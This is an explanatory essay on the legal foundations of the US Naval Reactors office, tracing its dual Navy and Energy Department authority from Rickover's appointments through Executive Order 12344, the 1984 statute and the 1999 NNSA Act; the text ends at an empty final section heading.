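# The legal basis of Naval Reactors' authority in the Navy and the Department of Energy

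## How one office came to belong to the Navy and the Department of Energy

Naval Reactors is the US government office that runs the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which supplies the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers. The office belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and one director heads both halves. Its work on ships' nuclear plants covers research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and final disposal. On the program's 75th anniversary, Naval Reactors (2023) counted 99 reactors and 79 nuclear-powered warships in operation.

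Admiral William Houston has been director of Naval Reactors since 2024. According to the online *History of Naval Reactors*, the director is also Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy. In the Navy, he runs Code 08 of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains ships, and also has a post on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. In 2026 the Navy is moving roughly 70 percent of that command's functions and workforce into new acquisition organizations. The Navy has not said publicly how this will affect Naval Reactors.

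### Who does the work

The headquarters in Washington is small for what it controls. Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), put its staff in 1980 at 359. Some engineers were each responsible for one kind of component, such as valves or reactor materials, on every ship. Project officers each coordinated the components for one class of ship, and a business section handled budgets and contracts. Seventeen field offices monitored work at laboratories and shipyards and reported directly to the director.

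Private firms do most of the development at two government laboratories, Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and Knolls, near Schenectady, New York. In the 1950s Westinghouse ran Bettis and General Electric ran Knolls. The program also built prototypes, full-scale reactor plants on land, most of them in Idaho, where engineers ran tests and submarine crews trained. Private yards such as Electric Boat in Connecticut build the ships, Navy-owned yards such as Norfolk help to maintain them, and Navy crews operate the reactors at sea. According to Bovey's *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, at the end of the 1950s the laboratories employed about 2,000 scientists and engineers, and headquarters had about 120 to direct them.

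This structure rests on four kinds of legal instrument. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President signs, or that Congress passes over his veto. An authorization act is a statute that approves government programs and sets terms for them, often for one year at a time; a separate appropriations act provides the money. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. It relies on powers that the Constitution or a statute gives him, and a later President can revoke it. Under a management and operating contract, a private firm runs a government-owned laboratory for a fee while the government pays the costs.

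### The Commission's reactors and the Navy's ships

At the end of the Second World War, some naval officers hoped for a Navy nuclear project parallel to the Army's Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. Congress ruled that out in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), which set out a program of government control over the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" and assigned it to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC took over the wartime laboratories and plants in January 1947. Anyone who wanted to build a reactor now needed the AEC's fuel, scientists and consent.

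The Navy had the ships, the ship designers and a reason to want a submarine that could stay under water for weeks, but the AEC had everything nuclear and, in 1947, little interest in propulsion. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), the AEC's own history of the program, concludes that the act clearly forbade an independent Navy project and that the Navy could not legally start work on a submarine reactor without the Commission's approval.

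The act left the armed forces two openings. Its section on military applications, quoted in President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, let the President direct the AEC to deliver fissionable material to the services, or to authorize them to make or acquire equipment. The Navy could not use this provision without the President. The act also set up a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives. The AEC had to consult the committee on military uses of atomic energy, but this gave the Navy no power to decide them.

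Congress rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* and left the Commission in charge of the government's reactor work. Section 25, which dealt with the Commission's internal divisions, later became the statutory basis for the civilian half of Naval Reactors.

### Rickover's two posts

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineering specialist, to the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a small group of officers and civilians to study reactor technology for a year. He came back convinced that a nuclear submarine could be built with a few years of hard engineering, but he had no organization to build one.

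In January 1948 he and a fellow officer, Louis Roddis, drafted a proposal to the AEC. It was signed by Vice Admiral Earle Mills, head of the Bureau of Ships, the part of the Navy that designed its vessels. The proposal's premise was that the engineering decisions concerned both agencies so closely that neither could make them alone. The AEC would therefore name the bureau as its agent for a submarine reactor, and the unit in charge would be part of both the Commission and the Navy.

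The AEC refused. Its scientific advisers, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer and James Conant, thought a submarine reactor feasible but wanted the work firmly under the Commission. In March James Fisk, its research director, told Mills that a dual organization was out of the question. Mills settled for a compromise in which Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, would control the reactor research, and the Navy would take part in it and handle the engineering needed for the submarine itself.

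Rickover thought this hopeless and, unusually for him, did nothing. As the weeks passed without progress, Mills came to agree. In April Mills told an audience that included most of the commissioners that less than 1 percent of the necessary design work was complete. In July he made Rickover the Navy's liaison with the AEC, and on August 4, 1948 he created a Nuclear Power Branch, Code 390, in the Bureau of Ships for Rickover to run.

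Two days earlier Mills had signed a letter, drafted by Rickover, warning that if the Commission would not act, the Navy would negotiate contracts directly with industry. Under the 1946 act, the Navy probably could not have carried a reactor project far on that basis, but the letter forced a meeting. Donald Carpenter, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, brokered a deal that brought in Westinghouse, and in December the company signed a preliminary contract with the AEC to build a land-based prototype.

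Meanwhile, the AEC reorganized and set up a division of reactor development under the physicist Lawrence Hafstad. The *History of Naval Reactors* dates Rickover's appointment as head of that division's Naval Reactors Branch to February 1949. He also remained in charge of Code 390.

Legally, this was less than Mills had asked for a year before. The AEC made Rickover one of its own branch chiefs, several levels below the commissioners, while the Navy employed him as a section head. The AEC never made the Navy its agent or shared its authority over reactors. Lawyers would call this a dual appointment, meaning that one person holds an office in each of two agencies and has the powers of both. Rickover received those powers by assignment, in which a superior lets a subordinate exercise powers that the agency already holds. Both posts rested on internal orders, and an agency can ordinarily undo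 by internal order what it set up that way.

### How he used them

Most of the program's money and contracts came through the AEC post. Bovey estimates that the Commission provided almost 90 percent of the research and development funding. The Commission, not the Navy, also held the laboratory contracts. Its full contract with Westinghouse, of July 1949, was an early example of what became the management and operating contract. The two sides estimated the coming year's operating cost at $2,431,430, and the AEC agreed to a fee of $121,570, about 5 percent, which would stay fixed whatever the actual costs. Neither side could yet say what work the reactor would need, so James Ramey, the AEC lawyer who drafted the contract, described the tasks in broad terms. Westinghouse's week-to-week work depended heavily on Rickover, the official who spoke for the customer.

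The Navy post let Rickover act for a second agency, and Hewlett and Duncan describe several advantages of this. Neither agency could easily keep information from him or act without his knowledge. He could assemble people and resources that neither would have provided alone, and he could sometimes skip one agency's procedures by appearing as the other's representative. When both were slow, he could draft a letter for Hafstad to sign asking the Navy for action, then draft the Navy's approval for Mills to sign. Even so, collecting the signatures often took weeks.

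In 1950, Rickover and Leonard Johnston disagreed over who would control construction of the submarine prototype in Idaho. Johnston managed the remote station that the AEC was building there to test experimental reactors. Labor and materials were scarce, and he wanted to control construction, purchasing and hiring across the whole site, including the prototype. Rickover wanted Westinghouse to hire and supervise its own construction firms, as its contract provided. He argued that he could no longer hold Westinghouse responsible for the result if Johnston's staff ran those subcontracts.

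The deadlock lasted two months. Rickover told Hafstad that if the reactor division sided with Johnston, it would take on a responsibility that the AEC had given to Westinghouse and that Hafstad did not want. Then, speaking as a naval officer and not as Hafstad's subordinate, Rickover threatened to find another site, implying that he would take the quarrel to the commissioners. Hafstad backed him. Westinghouse kept the construction job, and Johnston became the AEC's authorized representative for it, on the condition that Lawton Geiger, the AEC's manager in Pittsburgh and a Rickover loyalist, would act in Johnston's place.

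Hewlett and Duncan doubt that the threat was practical, since a new site would have wrecked the schedule. It worked because the contract already favored Rickover and because nobody on the AEC staff wanted the matter to go higher. His Navy rank gave him no right to overrule Hafstad; it gave him a way around him. (The two historians were AEC employees, and Rickover's office checked their manuscript for factual errors, so this is an insiders' account, though one that draws on files closed to everyone else.)

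The arrangement's obvious weak point was Rickover's career. A Navy captain who failed to make admiral had to retire after thirty years, and Rickover's fellow engineering officers tried to use this rule to remove him. According to the foreword to Duncan, the Senate declined to approve the Navy's list of new admirals in 1953 because his name was missing, and the Secretary of the Navy ordered a special selection board, which led to his promotion. The foreword, by a submariner who had worked with him, calls Congress "the real source of his power". No statute at the time protected the post or its holder, but influential members of Congress protected Rickover personally.

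### The civilian half changes agencies

By the early 1970s the AEC's branch had become its Division of Naval Reactors. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, divided its functions between new regulatory and research bodies. The regulator was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Naval Reactors went to the research body, the Energy Research and Development Administration, which lasted from 1975 to 1977.

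Congress folded that agency into a new Department of Energy in 1977. Section 309 of the department's founding act transferred the Naval Reactors division by name and treats it as a unit established by that act. The current text, *Naval reactor and military application programs* in the U.S. Code, describes the division as responsible for "research, design, development, health, and safety matters" concerning naval propulsion plants. It also lists "assigned civilian power reactor programs", a phrase that fits the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which the AEC had given Rickover's group to design and build in the 1950s.

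That last provision protected the civilian half of Naval Reactors, because another section of the same act lets the Secretary of Energy alter or discontinue units of the department but not abolish those that the act established. From 1977, a Secretary who wanted to close the office would have to go to Congress, a protection that Code 390 had lacked in 1948. But Section 309 contains nothing about the Navy, or about who should direct the office, for how long, or with what power over contractors. A Secretary could have kept the division and put someone else in charge of it, which would have ended the link between the two departments.

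The office moved within the Department of Energy once more. Section 309 originally put it under an assistant secretary. A 1999 law created NNSA and changed that section's wording, and since March 2000 the office has come under the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who runs NNSA.

On the Navy side, the office changed mostly in name. Code 390 became 490, then 590, then 1500 as the Bureau of Ships reorganized. It became Code 08 in 1966, when a new command replaced the bureau, and kept that number in 1974 under the Naval Sea Systems Command.

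Rickover headed both halves throughout, under three civilian agencies and a succession of Navy commands. No law joined the two posts, so they formed one office mostly because he held both. He retired on January 31, 1982, at the insistence of the Secretary of the Navy. The next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, the first single document to set out what the head of Naval Reactors could do in each department.

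## What the 1982 executive order assigns to one director

Rickover did not leave willingly, and the Navy had less than three months to settle what his successor would inherit. In November 1981 the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported, in *Admiral retired* (1981), that the Pentagon had announced President Reagan's decision to replace him. According to Duncan, Navy Secretary John Lehman gave "actuarial" reasons, since Rickover was about to turn 82. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role*, more bluntly cited his feuds with defense contractors, meddling in other Navy programs and arbitrary treatment of naval officers.

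Rickover's successor was Vice Admiral Kinnaird McKee, a submariner who had spent two years on his staff in the 1960s. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *ADM McKee Oral History Part 2 June 2000* (2000), McKee recalled that there was "nothing in writing at the time", that the rules had evolved, and that the only organization chart he knew of was in Chinese. After thirty-three years Rickover had hardly needed a charter, but a new director would have to show two Secretaries, the shipbuilders and the fleet what he was entitled to do.

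In remarks published by the Naval Submarine League, Admiral James Watkins, who then commanded the Pacific Fleet, says the Chief of Naval Operations called him back to Washington in the fall of 1981 to prepare the handover. Watkins asked William Wegner, Rickover's former deputy, to help him write the directives. McKee also worked on the text, so at least two of the drafters had served under Rickover.

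They wanted a statute. Lehman had agreed that the charter would be law before McKee took over, and its supporters attached it to an unrelated bill on the return of captured German war art, hoping to get it through quietly. Lobbyists for defense companies killed the amendment. According to McKee, neither of the yards that built nuclear ships, Electric Boat and Newport News, wanted the rules in law. Both had fought Rickover over claims for cost overruns, and both saw his departure as a chance to make his office more like the rest of the Navy. Lehman then offered to ask Reagan for an executive order. McKee accepted on condition that he could go on seeking a statute, which Congress passed in 1984. (McKee told this story eighteen years later, and he was no neutral in the quarrel with the shipbuilders.)

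### Purpose and authority

Reagan's stated purpose was to preserve "the basic structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program in the past" (Reagan Library, 1982). McKee also describes the order as a record of exactly what the program already did, which is nearly right. The *History of Naval Reactors* identifies one clear addition, a post on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, coded N00N, that Rickover never held.

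The purpose clause also affects how to read the rest of the order, which does not define several important words, including "supervise" and "concurrence." Anyone who had to settle their meaning would look at what Naval Reactors did before February 1982, because Reagan's stated aim was to keep it working the same way.

President Reagan signed the order "as President and as Commander in Chief" and cited no statute as his authority. Section 5 mentions Section 309 of the Department of Energy's founding act, but only to identify the functions that the Secretary of Energy must hand over. The order therefore rests on the President's constitutional position as the superior of both Secretaries, which allowed him to tell them how to run their departments within existing law. He could not use that position to give either department a power that Congress had withheld, provide money, or regulate private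 firms. The word "contractor" does not appear in the order.

### One head for two units

Section 1 describes an integrated program "carried out by two organizational units", one in each department. Under Section 2 the same individual heads both. That person needs a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and may be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired. (The order deals separately with the director's appointment and eight-year term.)

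While the order was in force, Section 2 barred the Secretary of Energy from putting anyone other than the director of the Navy half in charge of the civilian half, which Congress had left possible in 1977.

The units stayed separate on paper and kept separate budgets, which McKee counted as an advantage. The Department of Energy paid for most of his research and development and a substantial part of his staff, training work and shipyard representatives. Separate budgets also gave him two approval processes to work with. The Department of Energy's was lighter than the Defense Department's, so he used Energy money to start on the propulsion plant for a new attack submarine, the *Seawolf*, and to place early orders for equipment with long delivery times. Officials in the Navy secretariat and the Defense Department were annoyed, but the work went on.

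### The two lists

Sections 5 and 6 set out the director's responsibilities in the Department of Energy, and Sections 7 to 9 set out those in the Navy.

| | Department of Energy (Sections 5 and 6) | Navy (Sections 7 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| General grant | Perform the functions of the Division of Naval Reactors and any other naval nuclear propulsion functions of the department | Supervise "all technical aspects" of the Navy's nuclear propulsion work |
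| Laboratories and test plants | Direct supervision of Bettis, Knolls, the Expended Core Facility and the prototype plants | No equivalent |
| Research to disposal | Research, design, acquisition, construction, inspection, testing, operating procedures, maintenance, refueling and disposal of propulsion plants | The same list, with "procurement" in place of "acquisition" |
| Safety | Reactor safety and radiation control, including the power to set and enforce standards | The same words |
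| Training and staffing | Training, including at the prototypes; concurrence in choosing and assigning "personnel" who supervise, operate or maintain the plants | Training, including at the Nuclear Power Schools; concurrence in choosing and assigning "Government personnel" who do so |
| Administration | Running the program, with oversight of security, nuclear safeguards and transport, public information, procurement, logistics and finance | The same words |
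| Reporting line | To the Secretary of Energy, through the assistant secretary for nuclear energy | Directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, in addition to any other Navy assignment |
| Direct access | The Secretary, senior officials, and "all other personnel" who supervise, operate or maintain plants and support facilities for the department | The Secretary, senior officials, and "all other Government personnel" who supervise, operate or maintain plants and support facilities |

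Much of the table repeats because each Secretary can give the director only his own department's authority. A single list would have left unclear which department's authority the director was using when, for example, he approved a reactor design. The two nearly identical lists give him authority at every stage, whichever department it falls in.

The row for laboratories has no Navy counterpart because the laboratories belong to the Department of Energy. The program examines spent fuel from ships at the Expended Core Facility in Idaho. Neither list includes shipyards as places. The director supervises the nuclear work inside a yard, while other officials or a private company run the yard itself.

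NNSA's *Powering the Navy* calls the result "cradle-to-grave responsibility", a fair summary of a list that starts with research and ends with "ultimate disposition". Naval Reactors (2025) goes a little further, describing the order as setting out the office's "total responsibility". Rickover used that phrase for his own philosophy, but the order does not contain the word "total" or any word such as "sole" or "exclusive".

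### What "shall assign" means

Sections 5, 7 and 8 each provide that the Secretary "shall assign" a responsibility to the director. The order does not provide that the director "shall have" these powers, because Congress had given them to the departments and the President could not move them by order. He could, however, control how each Secretary used his ordinary freedom to delegate work. The 1982 order ended each Secretary's freedom to assign naval reactor work to anyone suitable and take it back the next day.

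The director therefore always acts with a department's authority. He uses the powers of the Secretary of Energy when he gives instructions to Bettis, and those of the Secretary of the Navy when he changes the procedure for refueling a submarine. If Congress moved the two laboratories to another agency, his supervision of them would end without any change in the order, because the Secretary of Energy would no longer have authority over them to assign. He also has no powers beyond those of the two departments. For example, he cannot license commercial power stations, because neither department does.

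Reagan's order left both departments intact and required them to choose the same subordinate to run their two units. This was a smaller change than the obvious alternatives. A new agency would have needed a statute, its own powers and its own money, and both departments would have had to deal with it as an outsider. An interagency committee would have left each decision with the department that already had it, as the Military Liaison Committee had done in the AEC's early years. Merging the two units would have taken the work away from one Secretary, and the Navy would have fought in Congress to keep its ships' engines, as the Department of Energy would have to keep its laboratories.

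The powers stay with the departments, so the director still has superiors. In the Department of Energy he was only a Deputy Assistant Secretary and reported to the Secretary through an Assistant Secretary. Congress later moved that reporting line to NNSA, although Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), a legal database's copy of the current provision, still prints the 1982 wording and records the transfer in a note. Duncan explains that in the Navy the director remained a deputy commander in the Naval Sea Systems Command, which was under another command, but now also reported directly to the Chief of Naval Operations.

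The order does not make the director's decisions final. Both Secretaries lost the freedom to give the director's tasks to someone else, but a superior who has to assign a task can normally still review how the subordinate performs it, and they kept that power.

McKee met this problem almost at once. A retired member of Rickover's staff proposed to the Secretary of Energy that he chair a group of advisers who would oversee Naval Reactors and to whom McKee would report. The Secretary, who had no technical background, said he needed some way to have confidence in the work. McKee could have pointed to Section 6, which sets out the reporting line and doesn't provide for a board. By his own account, he told the Secretary that the idea was unacceptable and that if he lacked confidence in his director, he should find another one.

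### "Personnel" and "Government personnel"

The two lists differ in which personnel they cover, and this could matter a good deal to contractors. On the Energy side, the director has concurrence in the choice of "personnel" who supervise, operate or maintain the plants, meaning that another official's choice cannot go ahead without his agreement. He also has direct access to "all other personnel" who do this work for the department. On the Navy side, both clauses cover only "Government personnel".

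The most likely reason for the difference is that the two departments relied on different kinds of workers. Private firms ran Bettis and Knolls, and their employees designed the reactors. If the Energy clauses had covered only government staff, the director would have had a right to speak to the officials who oversaw the laboratories but not to the engineers who worked there. The Navy relied on government personnel, with sailors operating its plants and civil servants maintaining many of them in Navy-owned yards.

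The employees of Electric Boat and Newport News are not Government personnel. Read literally, the Navy clauses therefore give the director no say over whom a private yard hires to test a reactor plant, and no right to question that person directly. He is still responsible for the quality of the work, because Section 7 covers construction, inspection and certification no matter who does them. McKee's account of the shipbuilders' lobbying suggests that the word "Government" may have been a concession to them, but McKee does not mention the wording, and the drafters may just have been describing the Navy as they knew it.

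The Energy clause seems to cover contractors' staff as well as the department's own employees. The phrase "for the Department of Energy" fits people who work on the department's behalf better than people on its payroll. A contractor's lawyer could argue that "all other personnel" means only the department's other employees, because the phrase follows a reference to the Secretary and other senior officials of the department. But that reading would make the word "Government" in the Navy clause redundant, and lawyers usually assume that drafters who vary their wording in parallel passages intend a difference in meaning.

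A right of access in an executive order binds the government's own officials, so an assistant secretary cannot insist that the director go through him. If a laboratory's operator refused to let the director speak to one of its engineers, the director would have to rely on the operator's contract, which is a separate source of control.

The access clause applies to government employees without such help. In August 2026 Admiral Houston visited Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, a Navy-owned yard in Maine. According to the shipyard's *Adm. Houston Visits PNSY, Recognizes Team Excellence*, he met the team testing the submarine *North Dakota* and praised another that had refueled the *Hampton* nearly four weeks early. The occasion was ceremonial, but Section 9 lets a director talk to these same employees without asking their superiors.

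### Authority over ships and crews

Naval Reactors' 2025 fleet count included 11 aircraft carriers and 66 submarines with nuclear propulsion, nearly half of the Navy's major combatant ships. Sections 7 and 8 of the order give the director technical authority over these ships, but he does not command them.

Section 7 covers "all technical aspects of the Navy's nuclear propulsion work". The word "including" introduces the list that follows, so its items are examples rather than limits. One item is "operating practices and procedures", which extends the director's authority beyond the shipyard to the procedures sailors follow when they start, run and shut down a reactor. The clause covers only technical matters that concern nuclear propulsion, so it excludes sonar, weapons, tactics and the ship's destination.

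The order does not define a propulsion plant, and practice has set its boundary. On the *Seawolf*, McKee considered himself mainly responsible for everything behind the forward wall of the reactor compartment. Naval Reactors designed the whole plant for the first ship of each class, including the engine rooms. For later ships of the class, it was responsible only for the primary plant, meaning the reactor and the systems that carry its coolant. McKee also argued for a larger weapons load and a tougher hull design on the *Seawolf*, and the ship included much of what he wanted. The order gave him no authority over those features. He succeeded because he was an experienced submarine captain whose views other submariners largely shared.

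#### Choosing and training crews

The director's role is "assistance and concurrence" in selecting, training, qualifying and assigning the government personnel who run the plants. The Navy's personnel office still chooses officers and issues their orders, but it needs his agreement. He can therefore block an officer's assignment to a nuclear ship but cannot make one on his own.

Directors have used this power mostly to decide who enters the program. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, and the interviews were notorious. McKee continued the interviews and thought his own were just as tough but less harsh.

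The director could decide who was fit to operate a reactor, but concurrence does not extend to promotion. Congress set the requirements for becoming an admiral, and the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganized the armed forces, required officers to serve first in a post shared with the other services. McKee thought that this took nuclear officers away from their ships, and he obtained an exemption for them. His successor kept it, but it had ended by 2000, and the program had to shorten tours at sea to make time for the shore postings.

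Training depends on the director's duties in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director sets the standard for an officer's study at a Nuclear Power School, which belongs to the Navy, and for the later stage, when the officer learns to operate a real reactor at a prototype that belongs to the department.

The order does not cover teaching methods, so each director is free to change them. Rickover opposed simulators because he thought trainees would treat them as a game. McKee thought even the best operators needed to see what their instruments would show in a serious accident, and he began building simulators into the training. He also had a laboratory develop a device small enough to fit through a submarine's hatch. Some captains were reluctant to practice losing propulsion under the Arctic ice, and the device let their crews study the warning signs without touching the reactor.

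#### Examining crews at sea

The order changed the director's legal position most on the examination of crews, though it does not mention it. According to Duncan, Rickover's own engineers at first questioned each crew when a ship was nearly complete and again after it refueled, and Rickover would not let the reactor start until he was satisfied. The engineers also planned to examine the crew of every ship in service every two years, but by 1964 there were too many ships for that.

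Nuclear-trained officers from the fleet were the obvious substitutes, but Rickover was an engineering specialist with no naval authority over seagoing officers, so he could not order them to conduct examinations. Wegner's solution was to use Rickover's post at the AEC, which was obligated to ensure that reactor operators were safe. On that basis he set up boards of fleet officers. Rickover chose every member and received every report. In effect, Navy officers were examining Navy crews under a civilian agency's mandate. There were eventually five boards, three in the Atlantic and two in the Pacific, and they inspected each nuclear ship at least once a year.

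After February 1982 a director no longer had to borrow authority in this way. The executive order listed operating practices, crew qualification and reactor safety among the director's Navy responsibilities, so a captain who doubted the director's right to test his crew could find it in an order from the President.

Duncan's account of an inspection also shows the limits of that right. A submarine board had four officers, led by a captain who had commanded a submarine. They reviewed the ship's records, ran drills such as a sudden reactor shutdown under water, questioned officers and enlisted men, and graded the ship in six areas. They did not touch the equipment or give orders to anyone on watch. The ship's captain could stop a drill that was going badly, and he remained responsible for the ship's safety throughout the inspection.

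Afterwards the board discussed the results with the captain and his squadron commander. Rickover received the formal report a few weeks later. If the ship had slipped in any area, he required a letter from the captain that explained why and listed specific corrections, and in bad cases he telephoned and shouted.

The order requires the director's concurrence in "qualification" and "assignment", which lets him refuse an officer's next post in a nuclear ship. This is the closest he comes to being able to dismiss a captain, a power the order does not give him. Refusal is a serious threat to an officer who has trained for nothing else.

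#### The captain's decisions

The line between technical authority and command is easiest to see in an emergency. McKee used to tell students at the Naval Academy that after battle damage, a captain has to decide whether to control the damage and go on fighting, control it and withdraw, or abandon ship. He argued that a captain who does not understand his engineering plant will end up leaving this decision to a junior officer, but he never suggested that it belonged to Naval Reactors.

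A 1968 case shows both kinds of authority at work at once. A Japanese monitoring boat detected abnormally high radiation near the submarine *Swordfish*, which was moored at Sasebo, Japan. The levels were about a thousandth of international limits, but the political reaction was strong. Wegner and two colleagues flew to Tokyo and spent a week going over the data with Japanese and American officials. The inquiry did not hold the *Swordfish* in port, and the ship sailed on schedule to meet its operational commitments. A board of AEC and Navy staff therefore had to meet it at sea to inspect its records and question the crew. The board found no sign that the ship had caused the readings.

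Port visits can make the limits of the director's authority unclear, because his safety responsibility includes the general public. When the Navy began naming submarines after cities, the Secretary of the Navy wanted each one to enter its own city for the commissioning ceremony. McKee thought it made no sense to take a nuclear warship into a large city for public relations, and he says the program made a point of avoiding crowded, busy ports. He does not explain whether he vetoed such visits or talked the Secretary out of them. The order would support an objection on safety grounds, but it does not clearly give the director final authority over where a ship may go.

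### A defect at sea

To see how the two chains fit together, suppose a submarine on patrol develops a leak at a valve in its primary system, the sealed loop of pressurized water that carries heat from the reactor.

The captain acts first. He follows emergency procedures that Naval Reactors wrote under Section 7, and he decides whether to reduce power, surface or break off the patrol. He reports to his superiors in the fleet, who decide where the ship should go. His report also reaches Naval Reactors, where McKee set up a control center so that headquarters could help with a reactor problem anywhere in the world. Until the ship reaches port, the director's engineers can advise the crew on what the plant can safely do. These first steps all take place on the Navy side.

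If the valve was simply a bad part, a shipyard replaces it. If the engineers find a flaw in the design, every submarine of the class has the same weak valve, and the work passes to the Department of Energy because the designers are at Bettis. Section 5 gives the director direct supervision of the laboratory, so he can order the redesign, pay for it from Energy funds and have the new valve tested on a prototype. He needs no request from the Navy and no agreement between the departments. Before 1949, the Navy would have had to persuade the AEC to take on the job.

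The new design then has to go into the ships. Section 7 makes the director responsible for specification, procurement, installation and testing on the Navy side, so he can adopt as a Navy official what he has approved as an Energy official. The valves go to the shipyards, largely at the Navy's expense. He also changes the operating procedures and has the schools and prototypes teach them. McKee's staff did something similar for steam leaks. They studied major leaks in experiments on an old missile submarine, the *Patrick Henry*, and revised the emergency procedures for submarines and surface ships.

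The director's authority in this sequence is weakest over the schedule. A fleet commander may not want to bring ten submarines home for new valves, and the order gives the director no express power to recall a ship. He can take the matter to the Chief of Naval Operations, his direct superior under Section 9, and to the Secretary of the Navy. He also has strong technical leverage, since a procedure that limits the reactor to low power until the repair would keep a submarine off most missions. Using a procedure that way would bring him close to commanding the ship, and a director who did it without good engineering reasons would probably lose the resulting dispute.

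### When the Secretaries disagree

The two Secretaries must agree before ending or extending a director's term. The order provides no way to settle disputes between them on any other matter.

Most disputes would probably be about money. Suppose the Secretary of Energy wants to cut reactor research to pay for something else, and the Secretary of the Navy objects. Section 5 requires the Secretary of Energy to give the director the work, but it does not set how much the department must spend on it. The Secretary of the Navy has no authority over that budget, but he can protest to the White House, and Congress can restore the money. McKee recalled that members of Congress rarely cut his budgets and more often asked whether he had requested enough.

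Contradictory instructions would be more awkward. If the Secretary of Energy told the director to stop tests on a prototype and the Secretary of the Navy told him to continue, he would have to stop, because the prototype belongs to the Department of Energy. He could continue any work on the ships that didn't depend on the tests. McKee made sure both Secretaries agreed before he went ahead with the *Seawolf*.

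Both Secretaries assign the director the power to set safety standards. If they wanted different radiation limits for the same type of reactor, the order has no rule for deciding which limit would apply. The director normally avoids this conflict by writing one standard for both departments, but he remains subordinate to both Secretaries.

Since both Secretaries work for the President, the final decision would be his. One dispute in McKee's time did reach the President, though it was between the director and an ally, not between the two Secretaries. In the 1980s Canada wanted to buy nuclear submarines from Britain or France. Britain had promised not to pass on nuclear propulsion information without American agreement, and McKee refused to agree because he thought the Canadian plan was badly conceived. The Canadian defense minister was furious, and the dispute led to a meeting with Reagan.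 It ended when the minister left office and Canada dropped the plan.

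## How Congress gave the order the force of law

The 1982 order rested only on Reagan's constitutional authority as President, which let him settle disputes between the two Secretaries and change the rules they worked under. Every later President would have had the same authority and could have revoked the order without asking Congress or giving a reason.

Presidents often replace their predecessors' executive orders. In April 1995 President Clinton set rules for classified information in Executive Order 12958. President Obama replaced them in December 2009 with Executive Order 13526, and officials who preferred the old rules had no legal claim to keep them. A note in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* identifies the paragraph of the new order that revoked Clinton's.

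A President can also excuse one official from following an order without revoking it. Courts seldom let outsiders enforce an order about the government's internal management, so the official would face little risk of being forced to comply unless the President changed his mind.

Naval Reactors depended on an order of this kind for 32 months. Reagan was unlikely to revoke his own order, but the shipbuilders who had defeated McKee's first bill could lobby the White House as well as Congress, and a presidential election was due in November 1984.

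### The sentence of 1984

The Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1985 became law on October 19, 1984. Section 1634, a single sentence, identifies the 1982 order by number and date and provides that the order's provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law". Congress did not copy the order's ten sections into the statute.

Congress protected the order's "provisions", so they would stay in force even if a President revoked the order itself. Because Congress said they would "remain" in force, the director gained no new powers on October 19.

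"By law" has to mean by statute. A government lawyer could argue that it also covers valid executive orders, since courts sometimes give them the force of law. But the President could already change the 1982 order by issuing another one, so under that reading Congress would have passed a sentence with no effect, and courts avoid reading statutes that way.

Before October 1984, a Secretary of Energy who gave the laboratories to another official would have disobeyed the President, who could forgive him. After that, he would also have broken a statute, which the President cannot waive.

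Section 1634 does not state a purpose, but it was most likely meant to give McKee the statute he had wanted from the start. It was a single sentence near the back of the annual defense bill, which gave lobbyists little to attack. The House had larger disputes over that bill, including one over the MX nuclear missile, as the vote database Voteview shows in *98th Congress > House > Vote 631*.

The short form locked in the order's entire text, including a spelling mistake. Section 5 refers to the safety of "navel" propulsion plants, an error that, strictly speaking, only Congress can now correct. The Code's editors still print it with the correction in brackets.

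### What the 1999 act added

In October 1999, after security failures at the nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and transferred the Energy Department's naval reactor work to its head, the Administrator for Nuclear Security. This could have disrupted the 1982 arrangement, because a new superior now held the powers that the Secretary of Energy had been required to assign.

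Section 3216 of the act, now section 2406 of title 50, provides that the director under the 1982 order "shall serve as" the NNSA's Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors. The NNSA Administrator took over the naval reactor work, but the section requires the Administrator to assign that deputy the responsibilities, authorities and accountability for all the functions that the order gives the office.

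In 1999 Congress also created a Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs, who runs the weapons work, and a Deputy Administrator for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation. The U.S. Code places both under the Administrator's "authority, direction, and control" and requires them to do what "the Administrator may prescribe". Section 2406, which covers the naval deputy, has neither phrase. An Administrator can therefore enlarge or shrink the other two jobs, but the 1982 order sets the content of the naval job.

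The director is still the Administrator's subordinate. Another section of the NNSA Act makes every NNSA officer answerable to the Secretary acting through the Administrator, to the Administrator, or to someone the Administrator designates. The same section bars Department of Energy officials outside NNSA, except the Secretary, from giving NNSA staff orders. An assistant secretary for the environment, for example, can write to the director about a laboratory's waste but cannot instruct him.

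Congress made the order permanent in 1984, although accounts of the program sometimes credit the 1999 act. Section 2406 defines the order "as in force pursuant to section 1634" of the 1984 act, so Congress knew in 1999 that the order already had statutory protection. The mistake is easy to make because section 2406 repeats the words "until changed by law" and has a numbered place in the Code. Until 2003, the 1984 provision appeared there only as a note below the section on the Division of Naval Reactors. The provision was still law, because a provision becomes law when Congress enacts it, wherever the editors of the Code print it.

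### When the order and the NNSA Act disagree

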